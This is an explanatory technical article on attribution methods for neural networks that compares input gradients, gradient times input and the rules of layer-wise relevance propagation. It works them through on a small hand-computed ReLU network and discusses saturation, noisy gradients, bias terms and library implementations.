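# Layer-wise relevance propagation and other attribution methods compared with input gradients

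## What does an input gradient tell you about a prediction?

Attribution methods explain single predictions of a neural network. Each takes a trained network and one input, and returns a set of scores, called an attribution, with one score for every part of the input, such as every pixel of a photograph or every word of a film review. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) state the task formally in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Given a network with inputs x = (x₁, …, x_N) and several outputs, the task is to find N numbers that give each input's contribution to a chosen output. For an image, the N numbers have the same shape as the image, and researchers usually display them as a heatmap, with red for pixels that raise the output and blue for pixels that lower it.

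The simplest candidate for these numbers is the input gradient, the partial derivatives of the chosen output with respect to each input feature, evaluated at the given input. Researchers proposed several of the other methods to fix its faults.

### From the network to its gradient

A neural network is a function built from layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In image models this function is very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

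Attribution usually starts from the logit, the raw score for a class, written f(x) below. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores to generate images that a network rates highly for a given class.

The following network is small enough to work through by hand and serves as the running example:

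h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
y = 2h₁ − h₂

At the input x = (2, 1), both sums equal 3, so h₁ = h₂ = 3 and y = 6 − 3 = 3.

Backpropagation finds the gradient by applying the chain rule from the output backward. The derivative of y is 2 with respect to h₁ and −1 with respect to h₂. At each ReLU the derivative passes through unchanged if the sum was positive in the forward pass, and becomes zero otherwise; here both sums were positive. Multiplying by the weights of the first layer and adding over the two hidden neurons gives

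∂y/∂x₁ = 2·2 + (−1)·1 = 3
∂y/∂x₂ = 2·(−1) + (−1)·1 = −3

The input gradient is therefore (3, −3). As a check, raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 takes the output from 3 to 3.03.

One backward pass yields all the partial derivatives, however many inputs there are. Deep learning libraries already contain the routine, because training uses the same chain rule to compute derivatives with respect to the weights. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) ranks gradient methods as the fastest and most straightforward for this reason. Ancona and colleagues point out that the alternative, removing inputs and rerunning the network each time, can take hours for a single image.

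The use of this gradient as an explanation goes back to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), which differentiated the probability of a class with respect to each input. The sign of the derivative shows whether increasing that input slightly would raise or lower the probability, and the absolute value shows how strongly. One test used a Gaussian process classifier, not a neural network, to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations. An epoxide is a group of atoms that generally makes a molecule mutagenic. The gradient for this feature was positive for almost all the non-steroids that contained an epoxide, but just below zero for almost all the steroids that did. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to the effect, an exception that a single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden.

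Simonyan and colleagues brought input gradients to deep image classifiers. They justified the method with a first-order Taylor expansion. Near a given image I₀, the score of a class is approximately the linear function wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient at I₀, and the size of each weight indicates how much its pixel matters. They took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest of the three color channels at each pixel, and called the result a saliency map. They then used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition, and reached a top-5 error of 46.4% with a network that had never trained on object locations (the winner, which had, reached 29.9%). The gradient is evidently large on the object often enough to help locate it, although a color-based segmentation step also contributed. A map that locates the object does not necessarily show what the network relied on.

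Users of attribution software may see the input gradient called a "gradient analyzer". The term comes from iNNvestigate, a Python library that Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) presented in *iNNvestigate neural networks!* as a common interface to many methods. An analyzer is an object that applies one attribution method to a given model. The user creates one with `create_analyzer("gradient", model)` and passes inputs to its `analyze` function, which returns an array of scores, typically for the output neuron with the largest activation. Users can replace "gradient" with the name of another method, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output backward among the neurons, or Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path. A gradient analyzer returns the same derivatives as correct hand-written gradient code for the same output. The documentation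 lists two versions, one that uses the library's own backward pass and another, mainly for debugging, that calls the built-in gradient.

iNNvestigate's shared interface makes it easy to forget that the arrays returned by different methods hold different quantities. Alber and colleagues described the methods only as "analyzing" a network, not "explaining" or "interpreting" it, and left the interpretation to the user. The iNNvestigate project page lists the plain gradient under "function" and puts LRP, Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input under "attribution", a narrower use of that word than usual.

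### Sensitivity and contribution

The grouping reflects a distinction that is easiest to see in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues imagine a forecast of someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10) whatever the amounts, so an extra dollar raises the forecast far more in the second investment than in the first. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes more to the $115,000 forecast, with $105,000 compared to $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, which is a slip, since the parts must add up to the total.)

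The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. The dollar amounts measure contribution, which is each input's share of the current output. Both rankings are correct, but you need the sensitivities to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to account for the $115,000. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities local attributions and contributions global attributions, and argue that explaining a prediction usually calls for global ones.

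The simplest way to turn a gradient into contributions is gradient times input, which multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its input. In a linear model this gives the contributions exactly. In the running example it gives (3·2, −3·1) = (6, −3). The two partial derivatives have equal magnitude and opposite signs, but the score for x₁ has twice the magnitude of the score for x₂. The scores add up to the output, 3, because both hidden neurons are active at (2, 1) and the network has no biases, so near this input it is the linear function y = 3x₁ − 3x₂. With biases, part of the output would not belong to any input, and the sum of the scores would generally differ from the output.

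The score of 6 for x₁ is larger than the amount the output would lose without x₁. Setting x₁ to zero takes the output from 3 to −1, a drop of 4, because the first hidden neuron switches off once x₁ falls below 0.5, and the slope with respect to x₁ changes from 3 to −1. The score of −3 for x₂ does match the effect of removal, because setting x₂ to zero leaves both neurons active and raises the output from 3 to 6. Gradient times input extends the slope at one point all the way to zero, so its scores equal the effect of removal only where the slope holds over that whole distance or where the deviations cancel. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of work on the inner structures of networks, similarly cautions that gradient explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them and cannot directly supply causal explanations.

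Multiplying the gradient by the input can also make an image heatmap misleading. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) consider a classifier that correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, every pixel of the ball gets a score of 0, whatever the gradient. The product can also look sharper than the gradient just because edges in the photograph become edges in the heatmap. A sharp heatmap from gradient times input is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the outlines shown in it.

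### When the gradient is zero

Sensitivity and contribution can come apart completely. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

which extends to two inputs an example from Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*. At (0, 0) the output is 0. It rises as the inputs grow, until their sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At (1, 1) the sum inside the ReLU is −1, the ReLU is off, and both partial derivatives are 0. Gradient times input gives (0, 0) as well, even though the output is 1 and would be 0 if both inputs were absent. Near (1, 1) the function is the constant 1, which amounts to a pure bias, and gradient times input assigns a bias to nobody.

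This is called saturation. The gradient is correct, since a small change to either input leaves the output unchanged. Even removing one of the two inputs entirely changes nothing, because the other is enough to produce the same output. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the zero gradients that these inputs did not matter.

Baehrens and colleagues had already considered what to do when the derivative vanishes. For a point at the top of a smooth hill, they suggested using the second derivatives, which show the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, but not whether to go left or right along it. They conceded that this gives no meaningful explanation when the function is flat around the point. The saturated ReLU function is flat around (1, 1), so no derivative there, of any order, can recover the role of the inputs. A better method has to use information from elsewhere, such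 as the function's value at a reference input.

### Why gradient maps look noisy

With real image classifiers, the more noticeable problem is that raw gradient maps look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Someone who has just written their own gradient code may well suspect that a bug is causing the graininess.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant while the same neurons are active and can jump when one switches on or off. In the running example, the slope for x₁ jumps from 3 to −1. A network with many neurons has many of these switching points, and a tiny change to the input may cross several. Smilkov and colleagues added noise too faint for a person to see to an image, then followed a trained classifier's derivatives for one pixel along the short line between the original and noisy versions. The network classified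 every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. They conjectured that such essentially meaningless local variation causes the grain in the maps. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Beyond about 50 copies, the maps hardly changed.

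Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, give a mathematical account of how depth produces such fluctuation. They began with networks that take a single number as input and have 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer the plot resembled a random walk, in which neighboring values are close, while with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which neighboring values are unrelated.

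They explain this by counting the routes from a neuron to the output. The gradient is a sum over all these routes, and a route contributes only if every neuron along it is active. Suppose that each of two inputs activates half the neurons in every layer, and that a quarter are active for both. Then only half of the neurons active for the first input are also active for the second, so the share of routes that the two inputs have in common halves with every layer. With random weights, the correlation between the two gradients is therefore 1/2^L after L layers, or about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the correlation fall much more slowly. In residual networks that combine them with batch normalization (a rescaling of each neuron's activity), it falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

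The proof applies to fully connected networks with random initial weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. It gives a reason to expect noisy gradients in a deep ReLU network, but it doesn't show how much of the fine-grained detail in a trained classifier's map comes from this effect. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) studied trained networks in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained otherwise identical image classifiers with smoothed versions of ReLU, using ten random seeds on each dataset. On average, the gradient maps contained more fine-grained detail when the activation function was closer to the true ReLU. They interpret this detail as a reflection of sharp transitions in the function the network has learned. On this interpretation, a method that smooths the map afterward describes a smoother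 substitute for the network, which makes the explanation somewhat less faithful.

This conflicts with the word "meaningless" in the SmoothGrad paper, though perhaps less than it seems to, because a grainy map can show the exact slope at one point and still be of little use for predicting what happens a short distance away. Graininess alone does not indicate faulty code.

### What the other methods promise

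Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a common form of LRP all return the same scores on a linear model with no bias when the reference input is zero. The methods measure different things when neurons switch on or off from one input to another. In the table, a baseline is a reference input, such as a black image.

| Method | What its scores promise to give |
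|---|---|
| Input gradient | The change in the output per unit of a very small change in each input |
| Gradient times input | Each input's share of the output, if the present slope held all the way to zero |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | The share of the output that reaches each input when fixed rules divide it backward, layer by layer |
| Integrated Gradients | Each input's share of the change in output from the baseline, using the average gradient along a straight line |
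| DeepLIFT | Each input's share of the same change, using the difference that the baseline makes to every neuron |
| Shapley-based methods | The average change in the output when an input joins the others, over all orders of joining |
| Guided backpropagation | The features of the input that excite the output, with negative signals removed at every ReLU |

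## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide a prediction among the inputs?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from a network's output, one layer at a time. At each layer it splits each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it, until the scores reach the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to give each pixel a score, called its relevance, that measures how much the pixel contributes to the output f(x) rather than how sensitive the output is to it, with all the scores adding up to f(x). A positive score marks a pixel as evidence for the class, and a negative score marks it as evidence against the class.

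### Conservation and its limits

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints and left the algorithm open. The output neuron starts with a relevance of f(x), usually the logit of the class. For the layers below, let Rⱼ be the relevance of neuron j, and let Rᵢ←ⱼ be the part of it that goes to neuron i in the layer underneath. Two equations must hold:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ
Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

The top equation requires neuron j to pass on all of its relevance. The bottom equation defines the relevance of neuron i as the sum of the parts it receives from the neurons above it. Together they guarantee conservation, meaning that relevance sums to f(x) in every layer. Any division that satisfies both equations counts as LRP, so two people can correctly apply LRP to the same network and photograph and get different heatmaps.

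Conservation does not guarantee a sensible heatmap. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier, whose output is a sum of one term per input, plus a bias. They divide the output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute value of each term. In the running example, the output layer computes 3 = 6 − 3, with 6 from h₁ and −3 from h₂. This rule gives h₁ two thirds of the output, which is 2, and h₂ the remaining 1. The scores add up to 3, but h₂ has a positive score even though it lowers the output. Under this rule, every input's score has the same sign as the prediction, so a heatmap for a positive "cat" score could never show evidence against a cat.

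For a linear model they preferred to give each input its own term and an equal share of the bias. In the example this gives 6 and −3, which again sum to 3. Checking that the total is conserved can catch arithmetic errors in an implementation, but it can't distinguish these two divisions.

### The basic rule

The same idea extends to deep networks. Neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the sum inside neuron j, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i (or the value of the input) and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. The complete sum, with the bias, is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. The basic rule, also called LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

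Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

At the input (2, 1), the running example has h₁ = h₂ = 3 and y = 3. The contributions to the output are 6 and −3, so the hidden neurons get

h₁: (6/3)·3 = 6
h₂: (−3/3)·3 = −3

The sum inside h₁ is 4 − 1 = 3, and its relevance of 6 splits into

x₁: (4/3)·6 = 8
x₂: (−1/3)·6 = −2

The sum inside h₂ is 2 + 1 = 3, and its relevance of −3 splits into

x₁: (2/3)·(−3) = −2
x₂: (1/3)·(−3) = −1

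Adding the parts for each input gives (6, −3). Gradient times input gives the same result, for reasons the next section explains. The intermediate numbers contain some extra information. For example, x₂ gets negative relevance by two routes, because it reduces h₁, a unit that raises the output, and increases h₂, a unit that lowers it. The score of 6 for x₁ combines 8 in favor of the output and 2 against it.

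The ReLU function does not appear in the rule. Bach and colleagues point out that once a neuron's relevance is fixed, the rule divides it based only on the contributions to the neuron's sum. LRP can therefore handle activation functions that have no derivative. A neuron that the ReLU has set to zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so it gets no relevance.

An input of zero gets no relevance, just as it gets no score from gradient times input. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues scaled the pixels from −1 to 1, so that blank paper had a nonzero value. The heatmap for a 4 then had strong positive relevance in the gap at the top of the digit, where a stroke would have turned it into a 9. When they explained the score for "9" on the same image, the gap had negative relevance, so the heatmaps showed the missing stroke as evidence for a 4 and against a 9.

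Biases prevent relevance from being exactly conserved between a neuron and its inputs. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 6 has input contributions of 4 and −1, and a bias of 1. These sum to 4, so the inputs receive 6 and −1.5, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1.5. With a bias of −1, the sum is 2 and the inputs receive 12 and −3, which total 9, more than the neuron's relevance. The user can leave this difference with the bias or spread it over the inputs.

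When contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their small sum produces very large relevances. For example, contributions of 4 and −3.99 sum to 0.01, so a relevance of 1 is split into parts of 400 and −399. These parts still add up to 1, but they could make everything else in the heatmap hard to see.

### Epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta

The epsilon rule, which Bach and colleagues proposed to keep such values under control, moves the denominator away from zero:

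Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ if zⱼ ≥ 0, with −ε in place of +ε if zⱼ < 0

With ε = 1, each sum of 3 in the running example becomes a denominator of 4. The hidden neurons get (6/4)·3 = 4.5 and (−3/4)·3 = −2.25. The same calculation one layer down gives x₁ 3.375 and x₂ −1.6875. These add up to 1.6875, so the rule has absorbed 1.3125 of the output. A very large ε would absorb nearly all of the output. Strictly speaking, the epsilon rule violates the constraints that define LRP.

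Both scores shrank by the same factor, 9/16, but only because every sum in this small network is 3. With no bias, the rule keeps the fraction |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε) of neuron j's relevance, so it mainly suppresses neurons whose incoming contributions nearly cancel. Bach and colleagues compared ε = 0.01 with ε = 100 on photographs, using a pretrained classifier with 1,000 classes. The larger value produced coarser heatmaps with less negative relevance. They suggested that much of the negative relevance comes from neurons with nearly canceling contributions, but they had checked this on only a few images.

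The gamma rule comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It reduces noise by boosting positive weights. With wᵢⱼ⁺ = max(0, wᵢⱼ), the formula is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Setting γ = 1 doubles the positive weights and leaves the negative ones unchanged. The contributions to the output become 12 and −3, so h₁ gets (12/9)·3 = 4 and h₂ gets (−3/9)·3 = −1. One layer down, the contributions are 8 and −1 for h₁, and 4 and 2 for h₂. The inputs get about 3.90 and −0.90. The total is still 3, but the evidence against the output is less than a third of what it was under the basic rule.

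The alpha-beta rule, also from the 2015 paper, treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Here zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions and zⱼ⁻ the sum of the negative ones, each with the matching part of the bias. If α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. All of the output's relevance then goes to h₁, and from there to x₁, because x₂ has a negative weight into h₁. The result is (3, 0). Someone who saw only this heatmap might conclude that x₂ was irrelevant, although removing it would double the output. In a ReLU network without biases, the gamma rule approaches the α = 1, β = 0 rule as γ grows.

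For their photographs, Bach and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1, which keeps some of the negative relevance. (Some software writes β with the opposite sign, so the same setting appears as α = 2, β = 1.) At each neuron with positive relevance, the negative parts total half as much as the positive parts, and the heatmaps are mostly positive.

The formula is also undefined when all of a neuron's contributions have the same sign. In the running example, both contributions to h₂ are positive, so the β fraction is 0/0. If the code treats this fraction as zero, the factor α doubles the relevance of h₂ and nothing offsets the increase. The inputs then get (8, −8), which total 0 instead of 3. A failed conservation test may therefore come from the rule itself, so it helps to look for such neurons before searching for a bug.

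### A separate rule for pixels

Hidden ReLU neurons are never negative, and a value of zero means that they are off. Pixels are different, because preparing an image for the network often shifts its values, and zero may then simply be a medium gray. The z-B rule therefore uses the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value hᵢ that a pixel can take. With wᵢⱼ⁻ = min(0, wᵢⱼ), it divides relevance in proportion to

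aᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻ = (aᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢⱼ⁺ + (aᵢ − hᵢ)wᵢⱼ⁻

The right-hand side is never negative. It measures how far the pixel raises the sum inside neuron j above the lowest value this pixel could have produced.

Suppose both inputs of the running example must lie between 0 and 4, and the basic rule has already assigned 6 to h₁ and −3 to h₂. For h₁, x₁ lies 2 above its minimum and has a weight of 2, which gives 4, while x₂ lies 3 below its maximum and has a weight of −1, which gives 3. The relevance of 6 therefore splits in the ratio 4 to 3, and the −3 of h₂ splits in the ratio 2 to 1. In total, x₁ receives about 1.43 and x₂ about 1.57.

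x₂ now has a positive score, the larger of the two. The z-B rule compares x₂'s value of 1 with 4, which would have lowered the sum inside h₁ much further. The basic rule in effect compares it with 0.

| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Sum over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −3 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.5 | −2.25 | 3.375 | −1.6875 | 1.6875 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4 | −1 | 3.90 | −0.90 | 3 |
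| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 6 | −3 | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Basic, then z-B with inputs from 0 to 4 | 6 | −3 | 1.43 | 1.57 | 3 |

Every row is a correctly calculated explanation of the same output of the same network, yet the score for x₂ ranges from −8 to 1.57. The −3 from the basic rule means the same as it does for gradient times input. A score of 0 means only that no route of entirely positive contributions leads from x₂ to the output. An LRP heatmap is hard to interpret without knowing the rule and its parameters, because the rule determines what counts as evidence.

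Bach and colleagues left the choice of rule to the user. They described their rules as heuristic and asked whether there was an analytical justification for dividing relevance in proportion to weighted activations. Deep Taylor decomposition, covered in the next section, was an attempt to provide one. Bach and colleagues also worried that dividing relevance one layer at a time could send it into a dead end in the lower layers, where it would be distributed randomly.

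### Different rules at different depths

Few people use one rule for a whole network. Montavon, Binder and colleagues treat the choice of rule at each layer as a way to improve the explanation, and software libraries call a fixed assignment of rules to layers a composite.

A guide to the code by one of the method's inventors, *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), which he later updated to match the 2019 overview, shows a typical composite. It explains why VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, recognizes a castle in a street scene. The logit for "castle" is 11.0, followed by 9.5 for "church". The code sets all the other class scores to zero and sends the 11.0 backward through four groups of layers:

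| Part of the network | Rule |
|---|---|
| Layers nearest the output | Basic |
| Middle layers | Epsilon, with ε a quarter of the typical size of the layer's sums |
| Lower layers | Gamma, with γ = 0.25 |
| Pixels | z-B |

In the resulting heatmap, the outline of the castle has positive relevance, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left have negative relevance. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Montavon uses the same order of rules with γ = 0.1 and a smaller ε.

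This order makes some sense given how the rules behave. The basic rule, used near the output, follows the network's arithmetic most closely. Farther from the output, nearly canceling sums have had more layers in which to inflate the scores, and the epsilon rule dampens them. The gamma rule favors positive contributions in the layers where relevance spreads out over the image. But conservation doesn't require this order, and a composite that produces cleaner heatmaps isn't necessarily more faithful to the network.

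The order has become something of a convention. *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation for the Julia package Julia-XAI, recommends the epsilon rule for middle layers and lists the gamma rule under lower layers, with a default γ of 0.25. *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, the documentation for the Python LRP library Zennit, describes its version of the z-B rule as common in the first layer. Zennit also offers a "flat" rule, which divides relevance equally, as if all inputs and weights were the same. Used for the first layer of the running example, after the basic rule, it would give (1.5, 1.5), which conserves the total but doesn't show which of the two inputs mattered.

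The parameters can matter as much as the choice of rule. The default ε in Julia-XAI is 0.000001, which in most cases makes the epsilon rule effectively the same as the basic rule. The middle layers of the VGG-16 composite use a far larger ε, which visibly filters the heatmap, so two people who report using "LRP-epsilon" may have run quite different methods.

### LRP as a changed backward pass

Code that computes input gradients already contains most of what LRP needs. Montavon breaks the basic, epsilon and gamma rules into the same four steps for each layer. The numbers on the right are from the first layer of the running example under the basic rule, where the hidden neurons have relevances of 6 and −3.

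| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ | (3, 3) |
| 2 | sⱼ = Rⱼ / zⱼ | (2, −1) |
| 3 | cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ | (3, −3) |
| 4 | Rᵢ = aᵢcᵢ | (6, −3) |

For the epsilon rule, the code adds ε to zⱼ in step 1. For the gamma rule, it replaces each weight with wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺ in steps 1 and 3. The z-B rule follows the same pattern but also needs separate copies of the positive and negative weights.

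Step 3 is the same calculation that backpropagation uses to carry derivatives through a linear layer, with sⱼ in place of the derivatives. A convolutional layer is also linear, so a library's gradient function can handle it without anyone writing out the connections by hand. The program runs the layer forward with the modified weights, computes s, uses the library to compute the gradient of Σⱼ zⱼsⱼ with respect to the layer's inputs, and multiplies the result by those inputs.

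The program has to treat s as a constant while it takes this gradient. Otherwise zⱼsⱼ is Rⱼ, which does not depend on the layer's inputs, and every score is zero. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest of several neighboring values. The *Tutorial* code treats them as average pooling when it passes relevance back, so relevance spreads over all the neighbors.

Several attribution libraries use gradient tools to implement LRP. Zennit computes LRP with its ordinary "Gradient" attributor combined with a composite. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, defines its LRP class as a subclass of `GradientAttribution`. Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* describes automatic differentiation as the fallback for any linear layer. Each library runs a backward pass but modifies it, so the result is generally not the model's gradient.

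### Rules for single operations

These libraries attach rules to whole layers or modules, such as a convolution or an attention block. When researchers design a new kind of module, someone has to write a new rule for it or rearrange the model to fit the existing rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which avoids this by defining rules for basic tensor operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Automatic differentiation works in a similar way, by combining the known derivatives of a limited set of operations.

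To train a network, PyTorch records the network's operations in a graph, then computes derivatives backward through it. DynamicLRP uses the same graph but propagates relevance instead of derivatives. It has rules for 47 operations, many of them trivial. Activation functions such as ReLU pass relevance through unchanged, and operations that only rearrange numbers reuse PyTorch's gradient functions. The rules for attention and normalization are less simple and are covered in the section on transformers.

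To divide the relevance of a sum c = a + b between its terms, a program needs the values of a and b. PyTorch doesn't store them, because the derivative of a sum with respect to each term is always 1. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the division, leaving a placeholder that Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues backward until it finds a stored value. It then recomputes a and b from that value, performs the division, and applies the postponed steps in order. They conclude that the running time grows with the size of the network at the same rate as for an ordinary backward pass.

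DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in the computation graphs of 15 vision, language and audio models, including VGG-16, Llama 3.2, Whisper and Mamba, without any model-specific code. Of the 25 missing operations, 24 were a variant of tensor splitting in Mamba, and one was a weight normalization in the speech model Wav2Vec2. This is good evidence that the software can run on many architectures, but it doesn't show whether the scores are faithful, because an operation counts as covered if it has any rule at all.

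In a separate test of faithfulness on VGG-16, Lee and Millan Arias replaced pixels with blurred ones, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. A larger area is better. DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared to 1.69 for Zennit's LRP and 0.73 for a plain gradient map. It was slower than Zennit, at about 22 images per second compared to 29, and used 2.3 GB of memory compared to 1.4 GB. Its small lead over Zennit may come from different rule settings rather than from working at the level of operations.

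The paper's addition rule deserves some caution because it divides relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b, the formula that Bach and colleagues had used as their example of a misleading decomposition. The result can also depend on how the program is written. In the running example, the basic rule gives 6 and −3 if the output layer is written as one matrix multiplication, but the addition rule gives 2 and 1 to the terms being added if the layer is written as two products and an addition.

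Users of general-purpose code also have to choose rules. For a vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias set γ to 130 in the convolutional layer and 0.001 in the linear layers, and sent no relevance through the softmax inside the attention blocks. They chose these settings to imitate an existing LRP method for transformers, and matched its score of 1.46 on the same test.

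## When does LRP say more than gradient times input?

In the running example, the basic LRP rule and gradient times input both gave (6, −3). They agree because the basic rule always returns gradient times input when ReLU is a network's only nonlinearity. LRP can then differ from gradient times input only through its other rules, or through how it treats biases and pooling layers.

### Why the basic rule follows the chain rule

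Suppose that the relevance of neuron j is its activation times some coefficient, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. This holds for the output neuron, whose relevance is its own value, with a coefficient of 1. Putting aⱼcⱼ into the basic rule and adding up everything that neuron i receives gives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼcⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (aⱼ / zⱼ) cⱼ

So the relevance of neuron i has the same form, aᵢcᵢ, with

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (aⱼ / zⱼ) cⱼ

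Backpropagation computes the derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ by the same formula, except that it uses the slope of the ReLU at zⱼ in place of aⱼ/zⱼ. These are equal for a ReLU, because both are 1 when the neuron is active (aⱼ = zⱼ) and 0 when it is inactive. The coefficient starts at 1, which is the derivative of the output with respect to itself, so it equals the derivative in every layer below. At the inputs, this gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ.

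In the running example, the coefficients are 2 and −1 for the hidden neurons and 3 and −3 for the inputs. The input coefficients are the input gradient, and they also appeared in step 3 of Montavon's four-step calculation.

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives an early version of the proof. It traces relevance through two layers, where the middle neuron's activation appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels, leaving only the weights. The paper states the result for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is slightly too broad. For example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1 and then stays flat has a slope of 0 at z = 2, but its ratio of output to input there is 1/2. The proof needs every straight piece to lie on a line through the origin, as in ReLU.

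Some implementation details can also break the equality. If the backward pass starts with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit, all the scores shrink by the same factor, from (6, −3) to (2, −1) in the example. A large ε shrinks them unevenly. Max-pooling layers preserve the equality only if all the relevance goes to the neuron with the largest activation, as the gradient does. Montavon's code treats these layers as average pooling, so it would differ from gradient times input even if it used the basic rule in every layer.

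The basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it has the same weaknesses. It gives (0, 0) for the saturated function in the first section, and its heatmaps are just as grainy. If an LRP heatmap of a ReLU network looks much smoother than the one from gradient times input, the smoothness comes from another rule or from one of these details.

### Where the bias goes

The proof requires zⱼ to include the bias. We can see why by changing the second hidden neuron to h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (2, 1) it now equals 2, so y = 6 − 2 = 4. Both neurons are still active, so the gradient is still (3, −3) and gradient times input is still (6, −3). These scores add up to 3, one less than the output.

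Under the basic rule, the hidden neurons get relevances of 6 and −2. The 6 splits into 8 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, as before. The sum inside h₂ is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so its −2 splits into −2 for x₁, −1 for x₂ and +1 for the bias. The inputs again get (6, −3), and the bias gets the missing 1. Its score is positive because the bias reduces h₂, and h₂ lowers the output.

A programmer might instead leave the bias out of the denominator. Then h₂ passes all its relevance to the inputs in the ratio 2 to 1, and the scores become about (6.67, −2.67). They add up to 4 but no longer equal gradient times input. This variant adds the bias's contribution of 1 to the inputs' scores, although neither input's effect on the output has changed.

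Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proposed reporting the bias terms separately. For any ReLU network,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

In the example, the bias is −1 and the derivative with respect to it is also −1, so their product is the missing 1. The proof treats each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. This gives a ReLU network without biases, in which doubling all the inputs doubles the output. Any such function equals the sum of each input times the output's derivative with respect to that input.

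Bias terms are often too large to ignore. Batch normalization adds constants that act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit ones. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions a network that classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly using only the bias part of its output, compared with about 1% for random guessing. The bias part can help distinguish images because the input determines which neurons are active, and therefore which biases reach the output.

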